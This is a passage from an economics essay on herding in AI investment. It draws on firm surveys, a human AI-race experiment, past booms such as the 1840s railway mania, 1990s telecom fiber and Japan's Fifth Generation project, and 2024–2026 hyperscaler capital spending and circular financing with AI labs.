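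Copying among customers could still affect what labs believe. When companies buy AI because their competitors do, labs' sales rise, and labs and investors may take those sales as independent evidence that AI is useful. This weakens the argument that investors who respond to growing sales are relying on solid evidence. In the European experiment, one piece of news about rivals raised planned AI spending by about a fifth, which suggests the effect could be noticeable.

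The survey measured planned spending, which may differ from actual spending. An executive can raise a percentage in a survey without committing to anything, and may forget about it before the next budget meeting. Some may also have given a higher figure because they thought the interviewer expected it, but if that were the main explanation, the foreign figures should have had a similar effect to the domestic ones. Cullen and colleagues hope to link the Italian answers to tax and customs records, which would show whether the informed firms went on to buy robots.

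The surveyed firms underestimated how much their rivals were investing in AI, and they planned to spend more when they learned the truth. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend information campaigns to speed up the adoption of AI. These plans to spend more don't show that labs and investors expect too much of AI, because a firm that corrects a mistake about its rivals may be making a better decision. Neither survey measured whether firms ended up expecting too much from the technology.

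If labs overestimate each other, accurate information might instead lead them to spend less. Few firms in the European survey had overestimated their domestic rivals, but the information tended to lower planned AI spending among those that had. The leading labs can follow one another's products and data center deals in the news, so they may misjudge their rivals' spending by less than a small Portuguese manufacturer would. They know less about each other's unreleased models and safety testing, so a false rumor could make a rival seem closer or less careful than it is.

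The lack of response to foreign firms probably does not apply to labs either. A builder in Finland rarely loses work to a builder in Italy, but American and Chinese labs offer models to many of the same customers, and their governments regard each other as rivals.

### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports an online experiment on safety decisions in a race. Participants played in pairs, each as the head of a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved a player forward 1.5 steps. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted about nine rounds on average.

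In each round, each participant earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that participant earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a further 100 units, worth £2, and the two split this prize if they tied. But a participant who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

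These rules make it possible to calculate what a participant can expect to earn in a race of nine rounds:

| Participant's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

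When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two participants who are always careful do much better than two who are always reckless. But a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a careful rival, and it adds little risk even in the 90% group. Each participant is therefore tempted to make one Unsafe choice and has reason to suspect that the other will too.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitudes to risk to affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they behaved in the race.

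The temptation to take one small risk may partly explain why the higher maximum made no difference. But participants took far more risk than they needed to beat a careful rival. In the 90% group, a winner who chose Unsafe 56% of the time had about a 50% chance of losing everything. In the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between the two rates was statistically significant in a simple comparison, so participants did not ignore the risk altogether, but it was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

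After the original predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. By the researchers' main estimate, if a participant who had just chosen Safe would have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next when the rival had also chosen Safe, that chance would be about 65% when the rival had chosen Unsafe.

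A different analysis, which the researchers had planned in advance to test attitudes to risk, puts the same person's chance at about 57%. This effect is smaller and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The estimates probably differ because this analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. By chance, some pairs will consist of two people who like to choose Unsafe, and their choices will match even if neither pays attention to the other. Allowing for this removes some false signs of copying, but it may also remove some real copying, because a pair can become reckless when one participant's early Unsafe choice provokes the other.

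The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both participants had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. The effect was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded participants' first choices. In a simpler analysis that did not let the effect depend on recent choices, participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. This may be because some people get ahead by choosing Unsafe and then keep choosing it.

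The experimenters didn't control what the rivals did, so these patterns can't show that one person's choice caused another's. Pairing participants with a computer that chose Safe or Unsafe at random would be a better test. They could also give some participants a head start, which would separate the effect of being behind from the habits that made participants fall behind.

Even a better version of this game would differ from the AI race in who bears the risk. In the game, a setback harms only a participant who wins or ties, so anyone who falls behind is safe from it. In the 90% group, a participant whose rival always chose Unsafe could do better by deliberately finishing second. A lab that drops out of a real race could still be harmed by a disaster that another lab causes. The participants were also strangers playing once for about £2, whereas labs compete for years, know who their rivals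 are and can respond when one of them cuts back on testing.

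## Past technology booms

Past technology booms lasted for years and ruined people, so unlike laboratory games, they show how investors behave when they have time to learn and a lot to lose. Three cases are especially relevant: British railways in the 1840s, telecoms in the late 1990s and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project in the 1980s. In each, many people acted on a belief that someone could have at least partly checked.

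### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's first modern passenger railway, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1840s it had paid its shareholders 9% to 10% a year for several years, while government debt paid about 3%. Promoters proposed hundreds of new lines, and *The Times* counted 1,263 projects in 1845. A railway company needed Parliament's permission to make landowners sell, so the mileage Parliament authorized is a good measure of enthusiasm. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gives these figures:

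| Year | Miles authorized | Railway investment (£ million) | Revenue per mile in service (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 2,129 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 1,918 |

Britain's railway investment peaked in 1847 at 7.3% of GDP, more than twice what the country spent on its military. Private individuals provided almost all of the investment.

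Railway share prices peaked in August 1845 and had fallen by two-thirds by April 1850. Companies kept building partly because of how they sold shares. An investor paid a small deposit and promised the rest in installments. Suppose the deposit on a £50 share was £5. If the value of a fully paid share rose to £55, the investor's stake doubled to £10, but the investor still owed £45 whatever happened to the price. *Deriving the railway mania* (Campbell, 2013) argues that these partly paid shares amplified the boom and let promoters finance many schemes at once. Later, companies had spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it.

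Investors expected far more revenue than the railways could earn. Odlyzko estimates that they expected £30 million to £60 million a year by the early 1850s, up from £6 million in 1845, but the railways earned £15 million in 1852. His estimate is uncertain because he inferred it from the size of the planned network and the profits people hoped for. However, the forecasts made for the railway companies also implied revenue of about £24 million in 1851.

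Specialists called traffic takers made those forecasts. They counted the people and goods already moving along a proposed route by road and canal, then estimated what a railway would carry. This method had worked very well in the 1830s. But in the 1840s rival companies were proposing lines through the same districts, and Odlyzko thinks the traffic takers probably counted the same customers several times. He calculates that without double counting, their method could not have produced a total above about £9 million. That total would have been too low, because the method ignored economic growth. Each forecast could look sensible on its own, and the mistake became obvious only when someone added them up. The shipowners studied by Greenwood and Hanson made a similar mistake when they overlooked their competitors' new ships.

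The science writer Dionysius Lardner made a similar calculation in the *Edinburgh Review* in October 1846. Existing lines needed about £3,000 of revenue per mile to earn a 5% profit. For the 9,000 miles then planned to do as well, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on rail travel and freight, and passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. Lardner put this in the middle of a 53-page article and did not explain what it meant for investors. Odlyzko found only one British editor who seemed to notice its importance, and two Americans who understood it. The same article reported that the average passenger traveled just 15 miles, but companies kept fighting for direct routes between distant cities.

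Investors learned about railways largely from the press. Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1845 that her sister Emily had prepared to manage the family's railway shares by reading every newspaper paragraph and advertisement about railways. The specialist railway papers were optimistic. *The Times* and *The Economist* were skeptical, but they mostly asked where the money for construction would come from, so readers who saw companies raising the money could conclude that the skeptics were wrong. The greater danger was that the finished railways would have too few customers.

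These investors were not mainly amateurs. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, examined the lists of people who had promised money to new railways. Women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, had promised 1.2% of the capital, while merchants had promised 30.7%. Railway directors and promoters also invested heavily, and their investments did no better than those of other experienced investors. This makes it less likely that the directors and promoters were swindling the public, but it also means that their willingness to risk their own money was poor evidence that their forecasts were right.

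### Could railway investors have known better?

Odlyzko considers the railway boom of the 1840s a collective hallucination, since simple arithmetic and public figures would have exposed it. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, finds that share prices were more reasonable than Odlyzko's view suggests. He compared dividend-paying railways with the 22 largest companies in other industries in each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. Judged by current dividends, railway shares were significantly overpriced in 80 of those weeks. But railway dividends were rising, and when Campbell allowed for their actual growth over the next two years, the shares were not overpriced in any week. When he allowed for six years of growth, they were overpriced in 41 weeks, because investors had judged the next two years well but had not foreseen the later collapse in dividends.

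Campbell's comparison covers only established railways, because new ones paid no dividends. He shows that shares in new lines were cheaper relative to the capital invested, as they should have been, but they may still have been much too expensive. On the York and North Midland railway, the parts authorized before the boom were earning 7.0% by 1849, compared with 0.6% for those authorized in 1845 and less than 0.1% for those authorized in 1846.

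Campbell also argues that investors could not have foreseen the potato blight of autumn 1845, the financial crisis of 1847, or how many new lines Parliament would approve. These events hurt the railways, but the main problem was too much track. Between 1847 and 1850, receipts at the ten largest railways rose by 44% while their mileage rose by 110%.

Odlyzko's argument is therefore stronger for 1846 than for early 1845, when nobody knew how much track there would be. Share prices fell sharply in autumn 1845, around the deadline for submitting new schemes, and Campbell thinks investors had realized how many schemes there were. Parliament still authorized a record mileage in 1846, and spending peaked in 1847. This fits the theoretical argument that prices restrain herding in shares more than in construction.

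Rational learning about a new technology, as in Pástor and Veronesi's theory, could also explain the railway boom and bust. *'The Greatest Bubble in History'* (Campbell and Turner, 2010) looked for a change in the returns investors required as large-scale adoption of railways became more likely, but found little evidence that such a change explained the rise and fall in prices.

The railways themselves remained, and Britain had three times as many miles in service in 1852 as in 1845. Enthusiasts had expected 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, but the network took until the early 1920s to reach about 24,000. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honor to the country but commercially "great failures." Economists and historians have criticized the network for its duplicate lines, but Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planners would probably have built something worse, because they would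 have shared the misconceptions of the time.

The boom also led companies to build the network years earlier. They invested about £158 million from 1845 through 1850. At the following decade's rate of about £10 million a year, the same investment would have taken some fifteen years instead of six. This comparison may somewhat overstate the difference, since companies probably invested less in the 1850s because they had already built so much. Even so, mistaken investors seem to have made a useful technology available much sooner, as in Caballero's model.

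### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, telecom companies spent on the order of $100 billion on new long-distance fiber-optic networks in the United States. A popular justification was that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year.

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days had once been roughly true. Traffic on the main American networks grew about a hundredfold in 1995 and 1996, doubling every 110 days. Growth then slowed to about 100% a year, which was still very fast, according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*. From the end of 1997 to the end of 2000, traffic grew eight- or ninefold, whereas doubling every 100 days would have multiplied it by nearly 2,000.

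The best-known source of the claim that internet traffic was doubling every few months was UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers and part of the telecom company WorldCom. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published the claim as UUNET's estimate for internet traffic as a whole, according to a message from Odlyzko that Mauch (2010) quotes on a mailing list for network engineers. Odlyzko's *Internet traffic growth* collects later versions. *Business Week* printed one in October 2000 without hard data. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecom regulator, wrote in a book that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. A reader who saw the claim in a government report, a business magazine and a former regulator's book could easily have taken it for three independent findings.

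The claim also became broader as people repeated it. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a discussion on the same mailing list, says that from 1997 to 2001 UUNET's executives were mostly describing the capacity of their own network. A company can double its capacity, the amount of traffic its network could carry, without gaining any customers. Yu (2010), in *off-topic*, recalled that the claim described UUNET's traffic during a limited period, and objected to the assumption that anyone had misled the public on purpose. On either account, the original statement was about one company, and the public came to believe it about the whole internet. UUNET's executives did encourage extravagant expectations, however. In a talk in May 2000, its chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, predicted at least millionfold growth over the next five years.

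Few people could check the claim directly, but anyone could check whether it was plausible. The US government had published traffic figures for the network it funded until it retired that network in 1995, and private carriers kept their figures to themselves. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, pointed out that doubling every 90 days for six years meant 16-million-fold growth. That much traffic would require 500 million people to each use 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most were using modems that could carry about 28,000 bits per second, and only for an hour or so a day. In 1998, two years before the *Business Week* article, Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, and his colleague Kerry Coffman had published an estimate that traffic was doubling every year.

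Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a belief spreading by repetition. Not everyone who laid cable necessarily believed it. Some companies may have expected to take customers from older carriers, and others could raise money so easily that they had little reason to question the forecast. But a belief about total demand matters most when many firms build at once, because they can't all succeed by taking each other's customers.

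Advances in optical equipment made the surplus worse by letting each fiber carry far more data. When the bust came, most of the new fiber was still unused. WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars on a worldwide network, also went bankrupt that year, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

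The unused fiber remained usable, and new owners could buy it cheaply and increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Over the following years, broadband and online video filled much of it. As with the railways, the demand came too late for most of the people who had paid for the construction.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The closest precedent for a race set off by beliefs about a rival's AI began in October 1981, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign researchers to a conference in Tokyo and presented a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer. The machines were meant to reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and pictures, and perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, at least a thousand times as many as existing computers. The project started in 1982 with about 40 researchers at a new institute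 in Tokyo.

Japanese firms had recently taken much of the market for memory chips from American ones, and many people in the United States and Europe believed that Japan would do the same in AI. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing. Feigenbaum was a leading expert on the kind of AI Japan was planning and had helped found two companies that sold it.

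The United States, Britain and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, soon had large programs of their own:

| Program | Who ran it | Years | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japanese government | 1982–1992 | Over ¥50 billion (about $400 million) |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | A group of American companies | Founded 1982 | Over $50 million a year in the mid-1980s |
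| Strategic Computing | The US military research agency DARPA | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| Alvey | British government and companies | 1983–1988 | £350 million |
| ESPRIT, first phase | European Community and companies | 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion ECU, a forerunner of the euro |

At the exchange rates of the time, Strategic Computing, Alvey and the first phase of ESPRIT together cost more than $2.5 billion, over six times what Japan spent on its project. The comparison is rough because the Western programs covered much more than AI. ESPRIT, for example, also funded work on chips and office systems. But the Japanese project was clearly smaller than people had feared. Western accounts had commonly put its budget at about $850 million, roughly twice what was actually spent.

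It is harder to say how much of the Western spending the Japanese plan caused. The link was fairly direct in Britain, where the government set up the committee whose report led to Alvey after a British delegation attended the Tokyo conference. Discussions of what became ESPRIT had started earlier, out of a general concern that Europe was falling behind Japan and the United States. DARPA's managers already wanted a larger computing program, and Japan gave them a persuasive argument to use in Congress. A shared belief about a rival can therefore bring funding to existing plans, even if the planners themselves aren't very worried about the rival.

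Officials could easily find out what Japan was doing, since the institute published its research and welcomed foreign visitors. Knowing whether the plan would work was much harder. AI researchers were best able to judge that, but many of them stood to gain if their governments took the threat seriously.

The Japanese project built parallel computers that reached the lower end of its speed target, but few people wanted them. Ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap, and the goals for understanding speech and pictures proved far too ambitious. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

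The responses also fell short of their largest goals. Strategic Computing set out to build a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. In a 1985 demonstration the vehicle followed a road at about walking pace. In the late 1980s DARPA cut back its AI work and put more money into fast general-purpose computers. MCC produced some useful software and began Cyc, a decades-long attempt to write down common-sense knowledge for computers. But MCC's members decided to close it in 2000. Alvey supported a lot of research but did not rescue the British computer industry. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies in the Fifth Generation project, bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

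Some of the spending produced useful results. Strategic Computing helped fund self-driving research at Carnegie Mellon University, where a small neural network learned to steer a van in the late 1980s. European companies and universities also became used to working together, and ESPRIT continued into the late 1990s.

A government that doubted Japan's plan could still have had good reason to respond. If there is a 10% chance that a rival will gain an advantage worth $50 billion, spending $1 billion to prevent it is worthwhile, even though the spending will probably prove unnecessary. The Japanese project's failure therefore doesn't prove that the responses were foolish, but it does show that a race can start and consume billions of dollars when the rival is far from the goal.

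### Booms that did not end in a crash

The railway and telecom booms are famous because they ended badly, and histories of bubbles include very few booms that turned out well. BIS, for example, compares AI with the canal and railway manias, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom, all of which ended in a fall in investment and a recession. These four booms are useful warnings, but they were chosen for the comparison, so they can't show how often booms end this way.

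*This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes Britain's railway boom of the 1830s as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. Share prices collapsed at first, but a few years later the lines begun during the boom were doing well. This success helps explain the disastrous railway boom of the 1840s, because investors had seen skeptics proved wrong and traffic takers' forecasts of demand come true.

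A fairer test includes every large rise in prices, whatever happened next. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) used American stock market data going back to 1926 and found 40 cases in which an industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. The other 19 cases include health care, whose shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

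Crashes were more likely after larger rises. An industry that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points over two years had a 20% chance of crashing. The chance was 53% after a lead of 100 points and 80% after 150. But investors who bought after an industry's shares had doubled did about as well as the market on average, because gains in some industries offset crashes in others. In the industries that crashed, prices first rose for another six months on average, gaining 30%. A skeptic who bet against such an industry could therefore lose money even after correctly predicting the crash.

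Booms were more likely to crash when prices had become more volatile and had risen at an accelerating pace, when newer companies' shares had done especially well, and when companies had issued more stock. Sales growth did not help predict a crash in the American data. By this measure, rising sales at AI companies offer little reassurance about their shares, though they are good evidence that people want the product.

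The forty cases are also not all independent. Software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment count as four cases in the late 1990s, although all four were part of the dot-com boom. Greenwood and colleagues adjust their statistics for this overlap and find similar patterns in other countries, but the true chance of a crash after a doubling could still be well above or below 53%.

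These figures measure share prices, not how often companies built too much or whether a crash delayed the technology. There is no comparable list of technology races started by fear of a rival, so nobody can say how often such races fizzle out as the Fifth Generation did. The missile race of the late 1950s also began with an exaggerated view of a rival, but it produced real weapons.

### Did railway building outrun safety?

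Of the three booms, the railway boom provides the best evidence about safety, because trains could kill people from the start. Parliament set up a railway inspectorate in 1840, and in 1842 it gave the inspectors power to delay the opening of a line they considered unsafe. Railways therefore already had something like a testing window when the great boom began.

Inspection did not always prevent failures. In May 1847, a new cast-iron bridge over the River Dee at Chester broke under a train, killing five people. An inspector had approved it months earlier. Its designer, Robert Stephenson, was one of the most respected engineers in the country, and other railways had similar bridges. Engineers did not yet understand how such long iron girders could fail, so a longer inspection might not have revealed the problem. A royal commission began to investigate only after the accident. The engineers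 needed a longer preparation window to do more research before they built.

Railway construction clearly ran ahead of safety knowledge, but the boom can't explain most of the delay in making railways safe. Some lines were already using the telegraph in the 1840s to keep a second train off a section of track until the first had left it. Parliament did not make this system compulsory on passenger lines until 1889, about forty years after the boom ended. It acted after a runaway train near Armagh killed about 80 people, and the same law required brakes that worked automatically along the whole train. Companies had resisted the cost of these measures, and the poor returns on lines built in the 1840s can't have made them more willing to pay. Engineers had learned over time how to make railways safer, but it took public anger and a law to make companies use that knowledge.

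To find out how much the railway boom contributed to accidents, researchers would need to compare accidents on lines built during the boom with those on similar lines built in calmer years, rather than rely on a few famous disasters.

The Fifth Generation race created less danger because most of the technology didn't work. Some computer scientists worried that the race would push the military into relying on AI too soon. In 1984 members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group, argued that Strategic Computing's planned systems could not be made reliable enough for combat. Slow progress gave everyone more time to consider this objection.

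### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, Wang and Chen (2026) call comparisons with earlier technology booms "useful but dangerous." They point out that AI differs from those booms in its supply chain and ways of making money, and they recommend judging chips, data centers, AI models and applications separately. A company selling scarce chips at a large profit may be worth its share price even if a company planning a speculative data center is not.

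Demand for AI is also harder to check than demand for railways or internet capacity was. Lardner could count passengers, and CAIDA could multiply the number of internet users by the speed of their modems. An AI system may do work that nobody paid for before, so there is no existing market to measure. An analyst today could still add up the revenue that all the planned data centers need and ask which customers would provide it. An implausible total would be a reason for doubt, but weaker evidence than Lardner had, because new uses could appear quickly.

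Railway lines and fiber kept most of their usefulness through years of weak demand. AI chips lose their value sooner, so a data center that is half empty for five years may never repay its cost, even if demand later picks up.

Other differences make mistaken optimism about AI more dangerous. Unlike railways, AI systems already do part of the research needed to improve them, so extra investment might bring later advances forward by more than the spending alone would suggest. Railway accidents were terrible, but they were small enough for the country to survive many of them, and engineers could study a broken bridge and strengthen the others. If an AI system caused a disaster on a much larger scale, there might be no chance to learn from it in the same way.

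In the 1980s, Western governments were reacting to Japan's plan for Fifth Generation computers that had not been built. The comparison with today's AI labs is weak here because their rivals have working products. Labs are therefore less likely to react to an imaginary threat, though they could still misjudge a rival's unreleased models.

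## AI spending, financing and share prices

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $245 billion on capital expenditure in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. By October 2026 they planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion that year, and each had raised its plan since January. In billions of dollars:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026, at the start of the year | Plan for 2026, in October |
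|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78 | 128 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | over 140 | 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 115–135 | 135–145 |

The amounts for 2024 and 2025 come from the companies' accounts. Amazon's are its operating cash flow minus its free cash flow, both as reported in Amazon (2026). The plans come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and the January figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's estimate. In June the BIS put total spending by the five largest hyperscalers, including Oracle, at more than $1 trillion for 2025 and 2026 combined. By October the total for the four companies in the table, which exclude Oracle, had passed $1.1 trillion.

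Not all of this money goes into AI. Amazon's total also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for about two-thirds of its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026.

Herding could explain why four companies raised their spending plans in the same year, but so could rising prices. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the global economy*, found that US export prices for AI-related goods rose markedly over two years while prices for other goods fell or barely changed. If equipment becomes 10% more expensive, a company that planned to spend $200 billion needs $220 billion to build the same data centers, so its budget rises even though its beliefs about AI haven't changed.

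Alphabet planned to spend more than analysts expected. Before its July results, analysts forecast capital expenditure of $187.8 billion for 2026, and the company then raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How the companies pay for it

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion over those twelve months, but the company spent $42.4 billion more than that (Amazon, 2026). *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Alphabet's free cash flow was −$9.1 billion in the third quarter alone, though a European fine and inventory purchases contributed. Meta's was −$2.1 billion, compared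 with $10.6 billion a year earlier (Xinhua, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*, 2026). Microsoft's cash flow, by contrast, comfortably beat forecasts while some rivals relied more on capital markets (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears*, 2026).

Companies that spend more than they earn have to raise money from investors or lenders. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June 2026, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. Meta plans a new class of nonvoting shares, which would let it raise cash without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). AI companies issued $243 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, and their share of all bonds issued by nonfinancial companies rose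 from about 4% to 8%. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, had about another $200 billion in loans to AI-related firms.

Some obligations are not counted in companies' debt or capital expenditure. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet had $1.08 trillion of commitments at the end of September. Most are contracts for future purchases, and the total exceeds five years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate. Meta will pay a fifth of the $41 billion cost of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, then rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

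This change in financing matters for the claim about correlated beliefs because AI spending now depends more on what investors believe. When a hyperscaler paid for data centers out of its own profits, its executives could build them even if investors thought the spending foolish. Alphabet now has to persuade shareholders, and many smaller firms have to persuade lenders.

### From a stake to reported revenue

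The dealings between Amazon and Anthropic show how circular financing turns an investment into revenue. Amazon agreed in 2023 and 2024 to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has since promised to buy at least $110 billion of services from Amazon over a decade. The money passes through Amazon's accounts in stages:

1. Amazon pays for its stake in Anthropic. The stake is an asset, so buying it doesn't reduce Amazon's profit. It doesn't reduce free cash flow either, because that measure subtracts only property and equipment.
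2. Anthropic signs the contract. AWS adds the promised purchases to its backlog, the total of signed orders it has yet to deliver.
3. Amazon buys chips and builds data centers, which counts as capital expenditure.
4. Anthropic uses the computers and pays for them. AWS reports the payments as revenue and deducts its costs, including a share of what it paid for the chips.
5. Other investors buy Anthropic shares at a higher price. Amazon revalues its own stake and reports the increase as a gain.

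In the third quarter of 2025, the last step added $9.5 billion to Amazon's pre-tax profit, equal to more than half of its $17.4 billion operating income.

Suppose Amazon invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it at AWS. At AWS's operating margin in the third quarter of 2026, about 39%, Amazon would report $10 billion of revenue and $3.9 billion of operating profit. The $10 billion would return to Amazon, which would in effect have exchanged computing that cost $6.1 billion to provide for a stake it valued at $10 billion. This may be an excellent trade if the lab succeeds, but the revenue is not evidence that anyone outside the deal wanted the lab's product.

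The real contract is less circular than this, because Anthropic has promised to spend far more than the $8 billion and will need money from its own customers and other investors to do so. Spread evenly over ten years, $110 billion is $11 billion a year, or about 6% of AWS's current annual sales. The contract could make up a larger share of AWS's backlog, up to 19% of the $578 billion of orders it had in September.

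BIS finds that circular arrangements provide a sizeable share of both the AI sector's financing and its expected revenue. The companies disclose few of the terms, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the money a lab pays a supplier comes from the lab's customers and how much comes from the supplier itself.

### One belief counted several times

When investors raise Anthropic's value by $100 billion, Amazon's 14.6% stake gains $14.6 billion and Google's 13.4% stake gains $13.4 billion. The business news then shows a higher value for Anthropic and higher profits for Amazon and Google, all resulting from a single judgment about Anthropic.

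Alphabet made $99 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic, and lost $8.7 billion on such stakes in the third, according to 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The second-quarter gain was more than twice what Alphabet earned from its operations. The SpaceX and Anthropic stakes are linked, because Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing power. If Anthropic ran short of customers, both stakes could lose value.

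Several suppliers' order books can depend on one customer's forecast. Amazon, Google and SpaceX all have large contracts with Anthropic, which signed them based on its own expectations of future sales. An investor may still take the suppliers' growing orders as three separate signs that demand for AI is strong. If Anthropic has overestimated its sales, all three suppliers have more orders than demand supports.

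Companies also buy computing power from one another, so one customer's money can appear as revenue several times. A bank might pay a lab $100 for AI services. The lab pays a hyperscaler $60 for computing, and the hyperscaler, short of capacity, rents $40 worth from a smaller cloud company. The three suppliers report $200 of revenue between them, but the bank spent only $100. Much of the industry works like this. Alphabet and Microsoft both rent capacity from outside providers, and Amazon's latest list of new AWS customers includes Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle. Even if each company's accounts are accurate, an analyst who adds up their revenues will overestimate demand, much as the railway traffic takers did.

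Fund managers also face pressure to buy AI shares, whatever they think of AI's prospects. AI firms grew from 24% of the value of the US stock market in 2022 to 40% in 2025, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. If AI shares rise 30% in a year and all others rise 5%, the market gains 15%, and a manager who owns no AI shares falls 10 percentage points behind. If she buys AI shares just to keep up, her purchase looks like a sign that one more investor believes in AI.

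Professional investors can adjust for some of these effects. The analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, dismissed Alphabet's third-quarter loss on its stakes as "accounting noise," and investors can disregard paper gains in the same way. The effects of contracts are harder to adjust for because the companies disclose less about them.

### The risk of spending too little

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. This sounds like confidence in AI, but someone who thinks AI will probably disappoint could say the same. Let p be the chance that demand turns out strong, U the loss from having built too little in that case, and O the loss from having built too much if demand is weak. Building is worthwhile when

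p > O/(O + U)

If a company would lose four times as much by building too little as by building too much, it should build even if it sees only a 21% chance of strong demand. Pichai also said Alphabet could use spare data centers for its other businesses, which is a reason to think the loss from building too much is small.

A company that builds too little could also lose in two ways. It would miss profits it could have made even without any competitors, and it might lose existing business to a rival that had built more. Executives rarely separate these losses, but some emphasize one more than the other.

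Zuckerberg's comments are the clearest example of a contest. In a 2024 interview he said there was a meaningful chance that many companies were building too much, but he thought they were all acting rationally, because a company that fell behind would be badly placed for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. In 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of spending too little was greater. Shared optimism alone does not explain why he kept building despite suspecting that the industry was overbuilding. He did share the belief that AI would be enormously important, though, and without that belief companies would have no reason to race.

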